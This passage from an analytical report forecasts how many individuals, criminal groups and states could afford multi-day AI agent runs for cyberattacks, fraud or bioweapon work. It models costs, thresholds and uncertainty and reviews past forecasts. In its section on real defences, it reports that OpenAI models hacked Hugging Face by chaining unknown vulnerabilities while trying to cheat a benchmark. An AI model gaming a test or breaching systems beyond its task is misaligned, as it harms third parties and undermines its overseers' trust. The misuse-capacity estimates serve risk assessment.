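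The definition of a user also affects the result. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses browsing records to identify households that have opened ChatGPT at least once. *The Agentic Economy* warns that a company may use AI for one function without making it part of its regular work, let alone handing work to agents. In *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, users first try a chatbot, then accept help inside their existing tools, and only later delegate tasks to an agent. Counts of chatbot users would therefore greatly overstate the number of people who have left an agent running for three days.

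### Organisational capacity as a second limit

The spread of military technologies also depends on more than money. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in a 2010 book that it depends on an innovation's financial cost and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes these as changes in recruiting, training or operations.

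Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a book review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, explains that most countries found it better to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles than to build their own. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less organisational change. As knowledge spread and the cost fell, more states became able to acquire them, yet many that could build them chose to rely on an alliance with the United States. The threshold model predicts that the number of capable states would grow, but not that many of them would choose to abstain.

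Suicide bombing is the opposite case, because it costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits, trains and plans. Horowitz used this difficulty to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it while older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Groups with many levels of decision-making find it harder to change tactics, and groups that succeeded with earlier methods have less reason to. Newcomers can have an advantage even when the technology is expensive. Germany gained on Britain after the dreadnought battleship appeared, partly because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

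Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility, but critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF argue that its size is a better measure. The dispute affects predictions about which groups adopt first, but both sides accept that organisations with enough money may still fail to adopt.

A multi-day run is cheap compared with most military technology, so in this respect it is more like suicide bombing than an aircraft carrier. One person can start a hosted run without changing any organisation. An army that wants to rely on such runs has to decide who approves them, what data the agents may access and who checks the results. Small, new groups may therefore use agents before large, established ones with far bigger budgets. This is an inference from older technologies, and agents could spread faster within large organisations if ordinary office software included them.

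For states, *Engines of Power* (2021) argues that the largest military effects of AI will come only after a long delay. It argues that a military's links to a wide base of AI engineers matter more than access to star researchers or the most advanced technology. It also predicts that the capacity to adopt AI will vary by application, so a state that runs agents well for cyber operations may be unable to use them in logistics.

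### Counting skill separately

The number of software engineers is a starting point for estimating how many actors have the necessary skill. Epoch AI estimates that there were about 30 million worldwide in 2025, with a range of 20 to 50 million, and cites a survey in which 47% of developers used AI daily. If the survey is representative, about 14 million engineers use AI every day, with a range of 9 to 24 million. The next table applies the assumed lognormal budgets to all engineers and to those who use AI daily.

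| Price | Share able to pay | Of 30 million engineers | Of 14 million daily AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $451 | 53% | 15.8 million | 7.4 million |
| $1,353 | 25% | 7.6 million | 3.6 million |
| $4,060 | 8% | 2.4 million | 1.1 million |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 32,000 | 15,000 |

These counts may be too low for hosted runs, because free harnesses let non-engineers run agents. But people who can pay for agents don't all learn to use them equally quickly. At the college where AI use reached 80%, language students took it up later than students in the natural and social sciences.

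Private runs require more skill, because someone has to install the serving software, spread a large model across several chips and fix it when it fails. People who already run open-weight models on servers have shown that they can do this, but their number is uncertain. Download counts don't measure it well, because one user or automated system can download the same model many times, and many downloads are of small models that run on a laptop.

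If one in ten of the 14 million daily AI users has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to budget, then about 1,500 of the 15,000 people who could pay $50,000 have it. The number is higher if well-paid engineers are more likely to have both the skill and the money.

An actor who lacks the skill can also hire a specialist, which costs $4,800 for a week at $120 an hour. This raises the cost of a hosted success from $4,060 to $8,860 and cuts the share able to pay from 8% to 3%. It barely changes the share able to pay for a private success, which already costs $50,000. If actors can find a specialist willing to help, lack of skill therefore limits those with small budgets much more than those who could already afford a private run.

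## Choosing the thresholds that matter for misuse

To forecast misuse from the number of actors who can pay, the forecaster has to state which thresholds an actor must pass. These thresholds differ by type of harm.

### Four thresholds

An agent meets the capability threshold if it can finish the harmful task. Below that threshold, price is irrelevant, because more attempts only produce more failures. An actor meets the cost threshold if its budget covers the cost per success. The scale threshold is the number of agents the actor must run at once. A single intrusion can shut down a company, but a fraud that takes $50 from each victim has to reach many people. An actor meets the independence threshold if it can work without a provider that could notice the run and stop it.

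| Threshold | What the actor needs | Figure from the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An agent that sometimes finishes the task | One attempt in eight succeeds |
| Cost per success | Money for enough attempts | $4,040 hosted, $50,000 private |
| Scale | Enough agents at once | $505,000 for 1,000 hosted runs |
| Independence | Hardware outside a model provider's control | $6,250 to rent for three days, $500,000 to buy |

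An actor must pass every threshold its plan requires. The binding threshold is the one that still stops an actor who has passed all the others. Cheaper runs let new actors cause harm only if cost was stopping them, either directly or by limiting the scale or independence they could afford.

### What Kimi K3 could do in July 2026

AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. They published the results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

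One test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network on which GLM-5.2 had stalled. The network has about 20 machines, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The other was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress towards a working exploit, and its highest level requires an exploit that gives the attacker control of the target.

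| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The 76% score and the result for GLM-5.2's full exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

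K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench entirely through partial progress. A partial exploit does not give an attacker control, so the score makes K3 look closer to the threshold than it was. K3 did pass the capability threshold on the network, because it completed the whole attack once.

Both results are uncertain because the samples are small. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. If 100 million tokens cost about $75, as in the reference run at K3.1 Pro's prices, each success would cost $750 at a rate of one in ten, but could cost as little as $170 or as much as $30,000 over the whole range. No successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

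K3 completed one attack in ten and averaged 17 steps per attempt. If it had the same chance of failing at every step, that completion rate would imply an average of only 12. Most attempts therefore seem to have passed the early steps easily and stopped at a few harder ones. A model that improves on just those steps could go from occasional to regular success quite suddenly.

### Limits of the test

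The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers had built in a path to the end, and the agent began with access to the network. These conditions make success easier than on a real network of the same size. AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had directed it to do so and given it initial access.

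AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on, so an attacker with an ordinary account might get much less from a US model than the table suggests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the evaluation. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

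Real defences do not always stop the strongest models. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Neither model was open-weight, but the incident is a reason not to assume that active defenders would reduce every agent's success rate to zero.

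### Later results

The July result for exploits was out of date within two months. By mid-September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, and in October it was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If GLM-5.3 scores about as well as Mythos, the best open-weight score more than doubled in three months. But small differences on this benchmark mean little, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between CAISI's two July reports.

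K3 had strong general ability but not strong hacking ability. The Decoder suggests its training data may explain this. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. If he is right, those outputs would have taught K3 a lot about programming but little about exploits, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks. Any delay between strong general ability and strong hacking ability can be short, as GLM-5.3 showed.

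The tests are also becoming less useful. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes AISI's two established simulated networks as nearly saturated, because the best models now complete every step on some attempts. AISI has also used a third network, which no model had solved when Claude Fable 5 came out. An open-weight model that reliably completes the two established networks will have passed a known threshold, but forecasters will need harder tests to measure how far beyond it the model is.

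### When harm depends on repetition

Some misuse requires little capability but a lot of repetition. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate real phones on tasks such as fraud, harassment and fake reviews. The tasks included actions that are harmful only in bulk, such as reporting a rival's posts. An open-weight model with only 8 billion parameters completed 39 of 50 misuse tasks, at an average of 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for people.

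At that pace, one agent would attempt about 4,450 tasks in 72 hours and complete nearly 3,500. A person working three eight-hour days would get through about 1,100, so the agent's advantage comes mostly from working around the clock. A model this small fits on a gaming graphics card. Renting one for three days costs about $10, or about a third of a cent per completed task.

Computing may then be one of the smaller costs. Each agent in the test controlled a physical phone, so a thousand agents would presumably need a thousand phones or equivalents, and accounts that the apps had not blocked. Because these costs don't fall with the price of tokens, a forecast based only on the cost of running the model would overstate how many actors could carry out this kind of misuse at scale.

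### Which threshold binds for each actor

| Actor | Binding threshold in late 2026 | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Cost of an independent success | A capable model on a gaming card |
| Criminal group | Capability against defended targets, or scale for mass fraud | Better open-weight models, cheaper runs |
| State | Scale, and capability near the frontier | More chips, a shorter open-weight lag |

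Individuals can often afford a hosted run but rarely a private one. In the earlier example, 8% of the class could afford a hosted success on the 48-hour task, and only 0.1% could afford a private one. If a model with a 16-hour time horizon ran on a gaming card for $10, a private success would cost about $80. That one release would expand individuals' access to private runs more than several years of falling prices on large servers. Their main obstacles would then be capability and skill.

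Independence matters less to an individual whose host does little monitoring, because the relevant price is then closer to the hosted $4,040.

A criminal group can weigh the cost of a success against what it expects to earn. If an intrusion brought in $100,000, paying $50,000 for a private success would be worthwhile, provided the group had the money upfront. A group with many acceptable targets can also tolerate a low success rate, so it is more likely to be limited by its capability against better-defended targets than by cost. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a year of real attacks in which people misused AI, and challenges the assumption that technical sophistication indicates how dangerous an attacker is. A group with modest skills may be dangerous if the agent supplies the skills it lacks.

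For mass fraud, the same group is more likely to run out of money. The assumed median budget of $20,000 pays for about 40 hosted reference runs at once or, if a small model is good enough, 2,000 runs on rented gaming cards.

States can easily pay for a run, but they already employ people who can break into networks. An agent therefore adds little unless it is better than those people or the state can run very many agents. Few states could quickly run 10,000, because the servers would cost $1.25 billion.

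In the best-known state case, the attackers relied on a provider's model. RAND Forecasting Initiative summarises Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's own model to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected. The group may have accepted the risk of detection because the closed model was much better than the ones it could download. If so, a shorter lag between closed and open-weight models could lead states to move their existing activity to models that providers can't monitor, without increasing that activity.

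### Biology as a contrasting case

Computing matters less when much of the work is physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from language models. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had received which treatment. Access to the models made no significant difference to success on the core tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that participants with AI made modest gains in intermediate progress.

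Computer-based work gave a different result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published trials, including one in which 57 novices answered biology questions. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Two earlier laboratory studies in the comparison had eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of a benefit, and the other found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it.

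The laboratory result suggests that a major obstacle would remain even if runs were cheap. An agent can plan an experiment for a few hundred dollars, but someone still has to obtain materials, handle them correctly and work out why an experiment failed. If those steps stop nearly everyone, cutting the price of a run by 90% would hardly change the number of people who succeed.

This conclusion applies to models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier. A trial of 153 people could also miss a small benefit, which would matter if many people tried. More recent evidence is limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial that tested whether its Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3 did. The participants wrote plans that nobody tested in a laboratory, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection has begun laboratory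 trials for more capable models. Laboratory automation could also weaken the obstacle, since the review reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on some automation tasks.

### Why more actors need not mean proportional harm

Extending the earlier chain of money, skill and intent to include the chance of success gives a simple risk chain:

successful attacks = A × I × K × S

*A* is the number of actors who can pay, *I* the share of them who intend harm, *K* the share of those who also have the other necessary capabilities, and *S* the chance that an attempt succeeds. If *A* rises tenfold and the other three stay the same, successful attacks also rise tenfold. But *I*, *K* and *S* will probably change too, because the actors who can pay only after a price cut differ from those who could pay before.

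Suppose 1,000 actors can afford to run the agents at first. If 1% of them intend harm, half of those have the other capabilities an attack requires, and 20% of attempts succeed, there is one successful attack. Prices then fall, and 9,000 poorer actors can afford the agents too. If 0.5% of these newcomers intend harm, 20% of those are capable, and 10% of attempts succeed, they add 0.9 successful attacks. The number of actors who can afford the agents has risen tenfold, while the number of successful attacks has risen from 1 to 1.9.

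Cheaper runs can also increase attacks by existing actors. If the original 1,000 had been short of money, a tenfold price cut would let them make ten times as many attempts, and they alone would account for ten successful attacks. A forecast that counts only new actors would miss this increase.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a more detailed chain for biological attacks. An actor has to pass *n* steps, and the chance of passing each one rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, *s(x)*. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are far more numerous than strong ones. The expected number of attacks by actors with power *x* is then proportional to

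x^(−a) × s(x)ⁿ

where *a* determines how quickly the number of actors falls as power rises. With many steps, the second factor outweighs the first, and the likeliest perpetrator is a powerful actor even though weak ones are far more common.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for each strong one, and that weak actors pass each step half the time while strong ones pass 95% of the time. If an attack takes 20 steps, it is about 380 times as likely to come from the strong actor as from all the weak ones together. If it takes five, it is about 40 times as likely to come from the weak actors. An agent that takes over many steps could therefore quickly shift the risk towards weak actors. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. If that step is laboratory work, an agent that takes over only the easier steps shifts the risk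 much less.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the steps leading to attacks by individuals or very small groups. In one scenario, AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning, so that an extra 10% of people with science degrees could make a virus as complex as influenza. The estimated number of people able to engineer a virus rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the estimated yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

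The difference arises largely because Righetti assumed that the people who gain the ability are less likely to use it. The assumed rates were about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology trying to make such a virus each year, compared with 0.03 in a million people with science degrees. Righetti doubled the second rate in the AI scenario, reasoning that easier attacks attract more attempts, but it was still well below the first.

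These estimates rely heavily on judgement. The 90% range for the original yearly probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a 70-fold spread that is much larger than the sevenfold effect of AI. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% without the AI scenario and 0.6% with it, a sixfold rise. The laboratory trial gives some reason to think that models from mid-2025 fell short of Righetti's threshold, though it tested different tasks.

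### How defence changes the thresholds

Defenders can use cheap agents too, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have used their strongest models to find flaws in important software. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by 21 major software organisations in June and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the announcement was about 490.

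Organisations are finding more flaws, but software has not necessarily become safer by the same factor. Some of the increase may come from greater interest in looking, and a fix protects only the users who install it. The counts also leave out flaws that organisations have found but not yet published, and Anthropic says its own project has found more than 10,000 serious ones.

Better defence can cancel out a fall in price. If the cost of the hosted reference run falls fivefold, from $505 to $101, while fixes reduce the success rate from one in eight to one in 40, the cost per success stays at $4,040. A forecast that holds the success rate constant therefore applies only to attacks on targets that have not improved their defences.

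### What incident data show so far

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 launched, and again in September. Falkman Olsson and Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is evidence against the strongest predictions of an immediate surge in attacks.

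Few victims go to the police, so asking people directly can capture crimes that official statistics miss. The US Department of Justice found that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*. Two surveys described in *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) also found that few scam victims had told the federal government or local police.

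Polls can still miss a substantial increase. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a separate survey with the same company, had 2,015 respondents. If the cyber polls were about as large and 10% of adults had experienced an incident, that share could rise by around 1.6 percentage points, or more than four million people in the United States, without being distinguishable from sampling error.

Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In the surveys Thomson-DeVeaux describes, about three in ten adults had at some point lost money or personal information to a scam, while one in ten said that someone in their household had lost money or given a scammer access to an account in the past year. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) counts only people who lost money and puts the figure at 17%. A trend is meaningful only if the pollster asks the same question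 each time. Questions about scams may also miss the intrusions that a multi-day agent makes possible.

A poll of individuals would miss many of those intrusions, because companies, hospitals and governments are more likely targets for a long, expensive run, and victims of espionage may not find out for years. The RAND Forecasting Initiative cites a survey in which half of respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the year to October 2025. That figure may be too high, since victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

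The clearest evidence of AI use comes from providers' logs, which do not cover private runs. As more attackers switch to private runs, known cases could level off or fall even if the true number is rising. The September poll also came too early to test the effect of independence, because GLM-5.3 appeared at about the same time and attackers had had little or no time to use it.

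## Combining the estimates and stating the uncertainty

The number of actors who can pay for a multi-day run depends on the cost of a success, the price trend and the distribution of budgets. The worked forecast combines these for December 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2030. It uses the 48-hour task that a downloadable model completes once in eight attempts. A success costs about $4,060 through a provider and $50,000 on rented servers. The forecast holds the task and the success rate fixed to avoid counting better models twice.

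In the central case, costs fall threefold a year, which is slower than the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given test score. On SWE-bench Verified, the yearly fall shrank from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold when Gundlach and colleagues included models that were poor value, and threefold is about midway between those two rates. It also matches the estimated yearly gain from algorithms, which is the relevant rate for private runs if chip rents stay flat.

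### How long until a given price

If a cost starts at *C₀* and falls by a factor *g* each year, it is *C₀*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Setting this equal to a target price *C\** and solving for *t* gives the waiting time:

t = ln(C₀/C\*) / ln g

A useful target is $500, the median budget assumed for individuals, because half of them can pay once the cost reaches it.

| Yearly change in cost | Hosted, from $4,060 to $500 | Private, from $50,000 to $500 |
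|---|---|---|
| Falls tenfold | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| Falls threefold | 1.9 years | 4.2 years |
| Halves every 1.1 years | 3.3 years | 7.3 years |
| No change | Never | Never |

An error in the starting cost shifts the date by a fixed amount. If the true cost is twice the estimate, the date is later by the time costs take to halve, which is about eight months if they fall threefold each year. Smaller errors have little effect. For example, the 29% gap between advertised and actual H100 rents in the October figures from EconoTimes would shift the date by less than three months at the same rate.

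The formula assumes that the whole cost falls. If a part *F* stays constant, the forecaster has to subtract it from both *C₀* and *C\**. For example, eight attempts need about $56 of cloud server time. If that part stays constant while the rest of the cost falls threefold a year, an actor with $500 has to wait 2.0 years instead of 1.9. An actor with $50 could never pay for the eight attempts, even if tokens were free.

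### Hosted runs

The individuals in this forecast are the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, with a median budget of $500 and a σ of 1.5. The small groups are the 10,000 assumed earlier, with a median budget of $20,000 and a σ of 2. The numbers of engineers and groups, and their budgets, stay constant.

For December 2030, when the $56 for servers is more than half of the cost, the steps for individuals are:

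cost = 4,060 / 3⁴ + 56 = $106

z = (ln 106 − ln 500) / 1.5 = −1.034

share able to pay = 1 − Φ(−1.034) = 84.9%

number able to pay = 0.849 × 30 million = 25 million

| Date | Hosted cost per success | Individuals | Small groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $4,060 | 2.4 million | 7,900 | 193 |
| December 2027 | $1,353 | 7.6 million | 9,100 | 193 |
| December 2028 | $451 | 15.8 million | 9,700 | 193 |
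| December 2030 | $106 | 25 million | Nearly 10,000 | 193 |

The other rows leave out the $56 for servers, which would lower their counts by 6% at most.

Every state can already pay for one success, so falling prices only change how many agents a state can run at once. Suppose an intelligence service would spend $5 million on an operation with 10,000 agents. Hosted runs would cost $5.05 million today, just over its limit. A private operation would need 2,500 rented servers, costing $15.6 million for three days. If prices fall threefold each year, the waiting-time formula gives about one year until the private operation costs $5 million. The service would still have to find 2,500 servers to rent.

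### Private runs

The calculation for private runs starts from $50,000. In a second branch, where a model that fits on one gaming card could do the same work, a private success would cost about $80. The probabilities in the last column are judgements based on Epoch AI's finding that such models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months on benchmarks, with extra time added for multi-day work.

| Date | Cost per success on a rented server | Individuals | Small groups | Chance that a gaming card is enough |
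|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $50,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 | Near 0% |
| December 2027 | $16,700 | 290,000 | 5,400 | 40% |
| December 2028 | $5,560 | 1.6 million | 7,400 | 70% |
| December 2030 | $617 | 13 million | 9,600 | 90% |

If a gaming card is enough, about 27 million engineers and nearly all the groups can afford to run the agents. All 193 states can afford to run them even if a gaming card is not enough.

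These figures apply to a capability that the best downloadable models probably have now. If a closed model first reaches a capability in December 2026 and downloadable models follow four to seven months later, private runs would become possible between April and July 2027.

Requiring skill as well as money reduces the private counts further. If one in ten daily AI users has the skill, as assumed earlier, the number of people with both rises from about 1,500 today to 76,000 in 2028 and 620,000 in 2030. If one in 10,000 of those people intended harm, there would be 0.15 such people today, 8 in 2028 and 62 in 2030. These last three numbers illustrate the method and are not predictions, because an intent share ten times higher or lower is just as easy to defend.

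### Changing one input at a time

The sensitivity analysis below varies one input at a time across its plausible range and holds the others at their central values. The ranges are based on the spread of published bills, the errors in time horizons, the intervals on price trends and the tenfold difference between spending 1% and 10% of income. The counts are the number of engineers who could pay for private runs on rented servers in December 2028.

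| Input | Range | Hosted | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | | 15.8 million | 1.6 million |
| Yearly fall in cost | 1 to 9 times | 2.4 to 28 million | 32,000 to 13 million |
| Runs per success | 24 to 2.7 | 7.6 to 24 million | 290,000 to 5.7 million |
| Median budget | $167 to $1,500 | 7.6 to 24 million | 290,000 to 5.7 million |
| Cost of one run | 2.5 times higher or lower (hosted), 2 times (private) | 8.8 to 23 million | 580,000 to 3.8 million |
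| Number of engineers | 20 to 50 million | 10.5 to 26 million | 1.1 to 2.7 million |
| Spread of budgets (σ) | 1 to 2 | 15.6 to 16.2 million | 240,000 to 3.4 million |

The yearly fall in cost has the largest effect on both counts, changing the hosted count 12-fold and the private count about 400-fold. Runs per success and the median budget have identical effects because the share of actors able to pay depends only on the ratio of cost to budget. The spread of budgets hardly affects the hosted count but has the fourth-largest effect on the private count.

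By 2028, 97% of small groups can pay for a successful hosted run, so the number that can pay would be five times as large if there were 50,000 groups instead of 10,000.

The ranking also depends on the date being forecast. The price trend has no effect on today's count, but if the first four inputs vary independently, it accounts for 27% of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio of hosted cost to budget after one year, 60% after two and 86% after four. Better data on agents' token use would therefore improve a forecast for 2027 much more than one for 2030.

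### Running the chain as a simulation

A simulation varies all the inputs together by drawing a value for each from its range and calculating the resulting number of actors. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results give a 90% interval. For private runs, each repetition should also draw a release date for the open-weight model and set the number of actors to zero before that date.

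The inputs multiply, and so do their errors. If the true cost of a run is 2.5 times the estimate, each success takes three times as many attempts, and prices do not fall at all for two years, the cost in 2028 will be 68 times too high. Independent inputs rarely all err in the same direction, however. If each input *i* has a 90% range from its central value divided by *rᵢ* to its central value times *rᵢ*, and all of them are lognormal, the range of the product is a factor *R* either way:

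ln R = √(Σ (ln rᵢ)²)

For the hosted cost in December 2028, the factors are 2.5 for the run, 3 for the number of attempts and 9 for two years of the price trend. Together they give an *R* of about 14, so the 90% interval around $451 is $33 to $6,200. Adding the uncertainty about the median budget gives an estimate of 1.0 million to 29 million engineers who can pay. The same calculation for private runs gives 8,000 to 18 million.

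The hosted interval is lopsided. Half the engineers can already pay at the central cost estimate, so much lower costs can at most double the count, while much higher costs can cut it by more than 90%.

The simulation also estimates the chance that a hosted success costs under $500 in tokens, at 18% in December 2027, 53% in December 2028 and 79% in December 2030.

### Checking the width of the interval

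Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how fast such errors grow in practice. They took the cost histories of 53 improving technologies, from transistors to beer, and made thousands of forecasts from past dates using only data available at the time. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

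K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated trend.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Two curves that Farmer and Lafond fitted to this relationship imply a *K* of 0.54 to 0.86 for a cost that falls threefold a year. This extrapolates beyond their data, in which the fastest decline was 2.3-fold a year, for DNA sequencing. A forecast based on five past changes would then typically be off by a factor of 3.6 to 7.5 after two years and 8 to 26 after four.

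The range of 1 to 9 for the yearly fall gives a typical error of 3.8 after two years and 14 after four. The simulation's two-year interval is therefore near the narrow end of what experience with other technologies suggests. It may still be too narrow, because the formula requires more than three yearly changes and the best data on AI prices cover only 20 months.

### Inputs that move together

A simulation that draws every input independently gives the wrong range when one cause affects several of them. Suppose chip rents and the number of chips that a good model needs each have a 90% range from half to twice the expected value. If they vary independently, the 90% range for their product is a factor of 2.7 either way. If strong demand for capable agents raises both at once, the range is a factor of 4.

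A good open-weight release can make private runs possible but also more expensive, because it increases demand for chips. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand for chips in early 2026 partly to GLM, Kimi K2.5 and similar releases, which greatly increased the use of open models, and partly to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion. Prices then rose across the supply chain, including for memory.

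Other linked inputs have effects that offset each other. A larger model needs more chips per run but usually fewer attempts per success. A simulation that draws size and success rate separately will include many huge, unreliable models that nobody would choose. Drawing each model's size, price and success rate together avoids this.

For demand, a simple method is to draw one shared value *D* in each repetition and calculate every affected input from it:

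xᵢ = ρ × D + √(1 − ρ²) × eᵢ

Here *xᵢ* is how far the logarithm of input *i* is from its central value, in standard deviations. *D* and *eᵢ* are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With ρ at 0.7, any two of these inputs have a correlation of about 0.5. If an input falls when demand is high, ρ is negative for that input.

Token prices and chip rents need separate values of ρ because they don't always move together. In November 2026, paid token use rose 79% from the month before while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Chip rents rose over the same month. Hosted runs may therefore have become cheaper while private ones became more expensive. However, an average price weighted by use can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models.

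One market estimate of future chip rents is Silicon Data's forward curve, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as the industry's shared expectation of on-demand prices. The curve may overstate the rents buyers expect, because long-term contracts sometimes cost more than renting on demand when companies pay extra to be sure of getting chips.

### Errors in the model

Widening the ranges does not account for events that the chain leaves out. If developers stopped publishing weights, private users would lose most of the threefold yearly gain from better models. If chips alone cut the cost of runs by a factor of 1.4 each year, a successful private run would cost $25,500 in December 2028, and 130,000 engineers could afford one instead of 1.6 million. The number of private users for any new capability would be zero.

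If a jump in efficiency let a capable model run on a gaming card, the count would rise to 27 million, above the simulation's interval of 8,000 to 18 million. Hosted prices would probably fall too, since providers could serve the same small model.

| Private runs in December 2028 | Assumed probability | Cost per success | Engineers able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open releases stop | 10% | $25,500 | 130,000 |
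| A rented server is still necessary | 20% | $5,560 | 1.6 million |
| A gaming card is enough | 70% | $80 | 27 million |

The weighted average is 19 million, which matches none of the scenarios, so reporting them separately is more informative. On these assumptions, the count will probably be above 20 million, with a 30% chance that it is below about 2 million.

Switching to another kind of trend may not make the forecast much more accurate. Wright's law links cost to cumulative production, and the generalised Moore's law links it to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

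### How past forecasts did

The closest precedent for multiplying estimates in this way is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" report. Cotra combined spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate that AI would match human abilities around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs of this forecast, and of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with what happened. The estimates for spending and computation per dollar were close. But algorithms improved about 200% a year instead of the predicted 30%, and several smaller errors also made the predicted growth too low. As a result, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

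Putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's version moves its date to 2030. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the component she had studied least, and she based her estimate of it mainly on one paper about image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, with distributions in place of single values, could have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. The yearly fall in cost plays the same role in the count of actors, and the evidence for that fall on agent tasks is also thin.

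Other forecasts based on computing power have also changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the results most. AI experts also underestimated them, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

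| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
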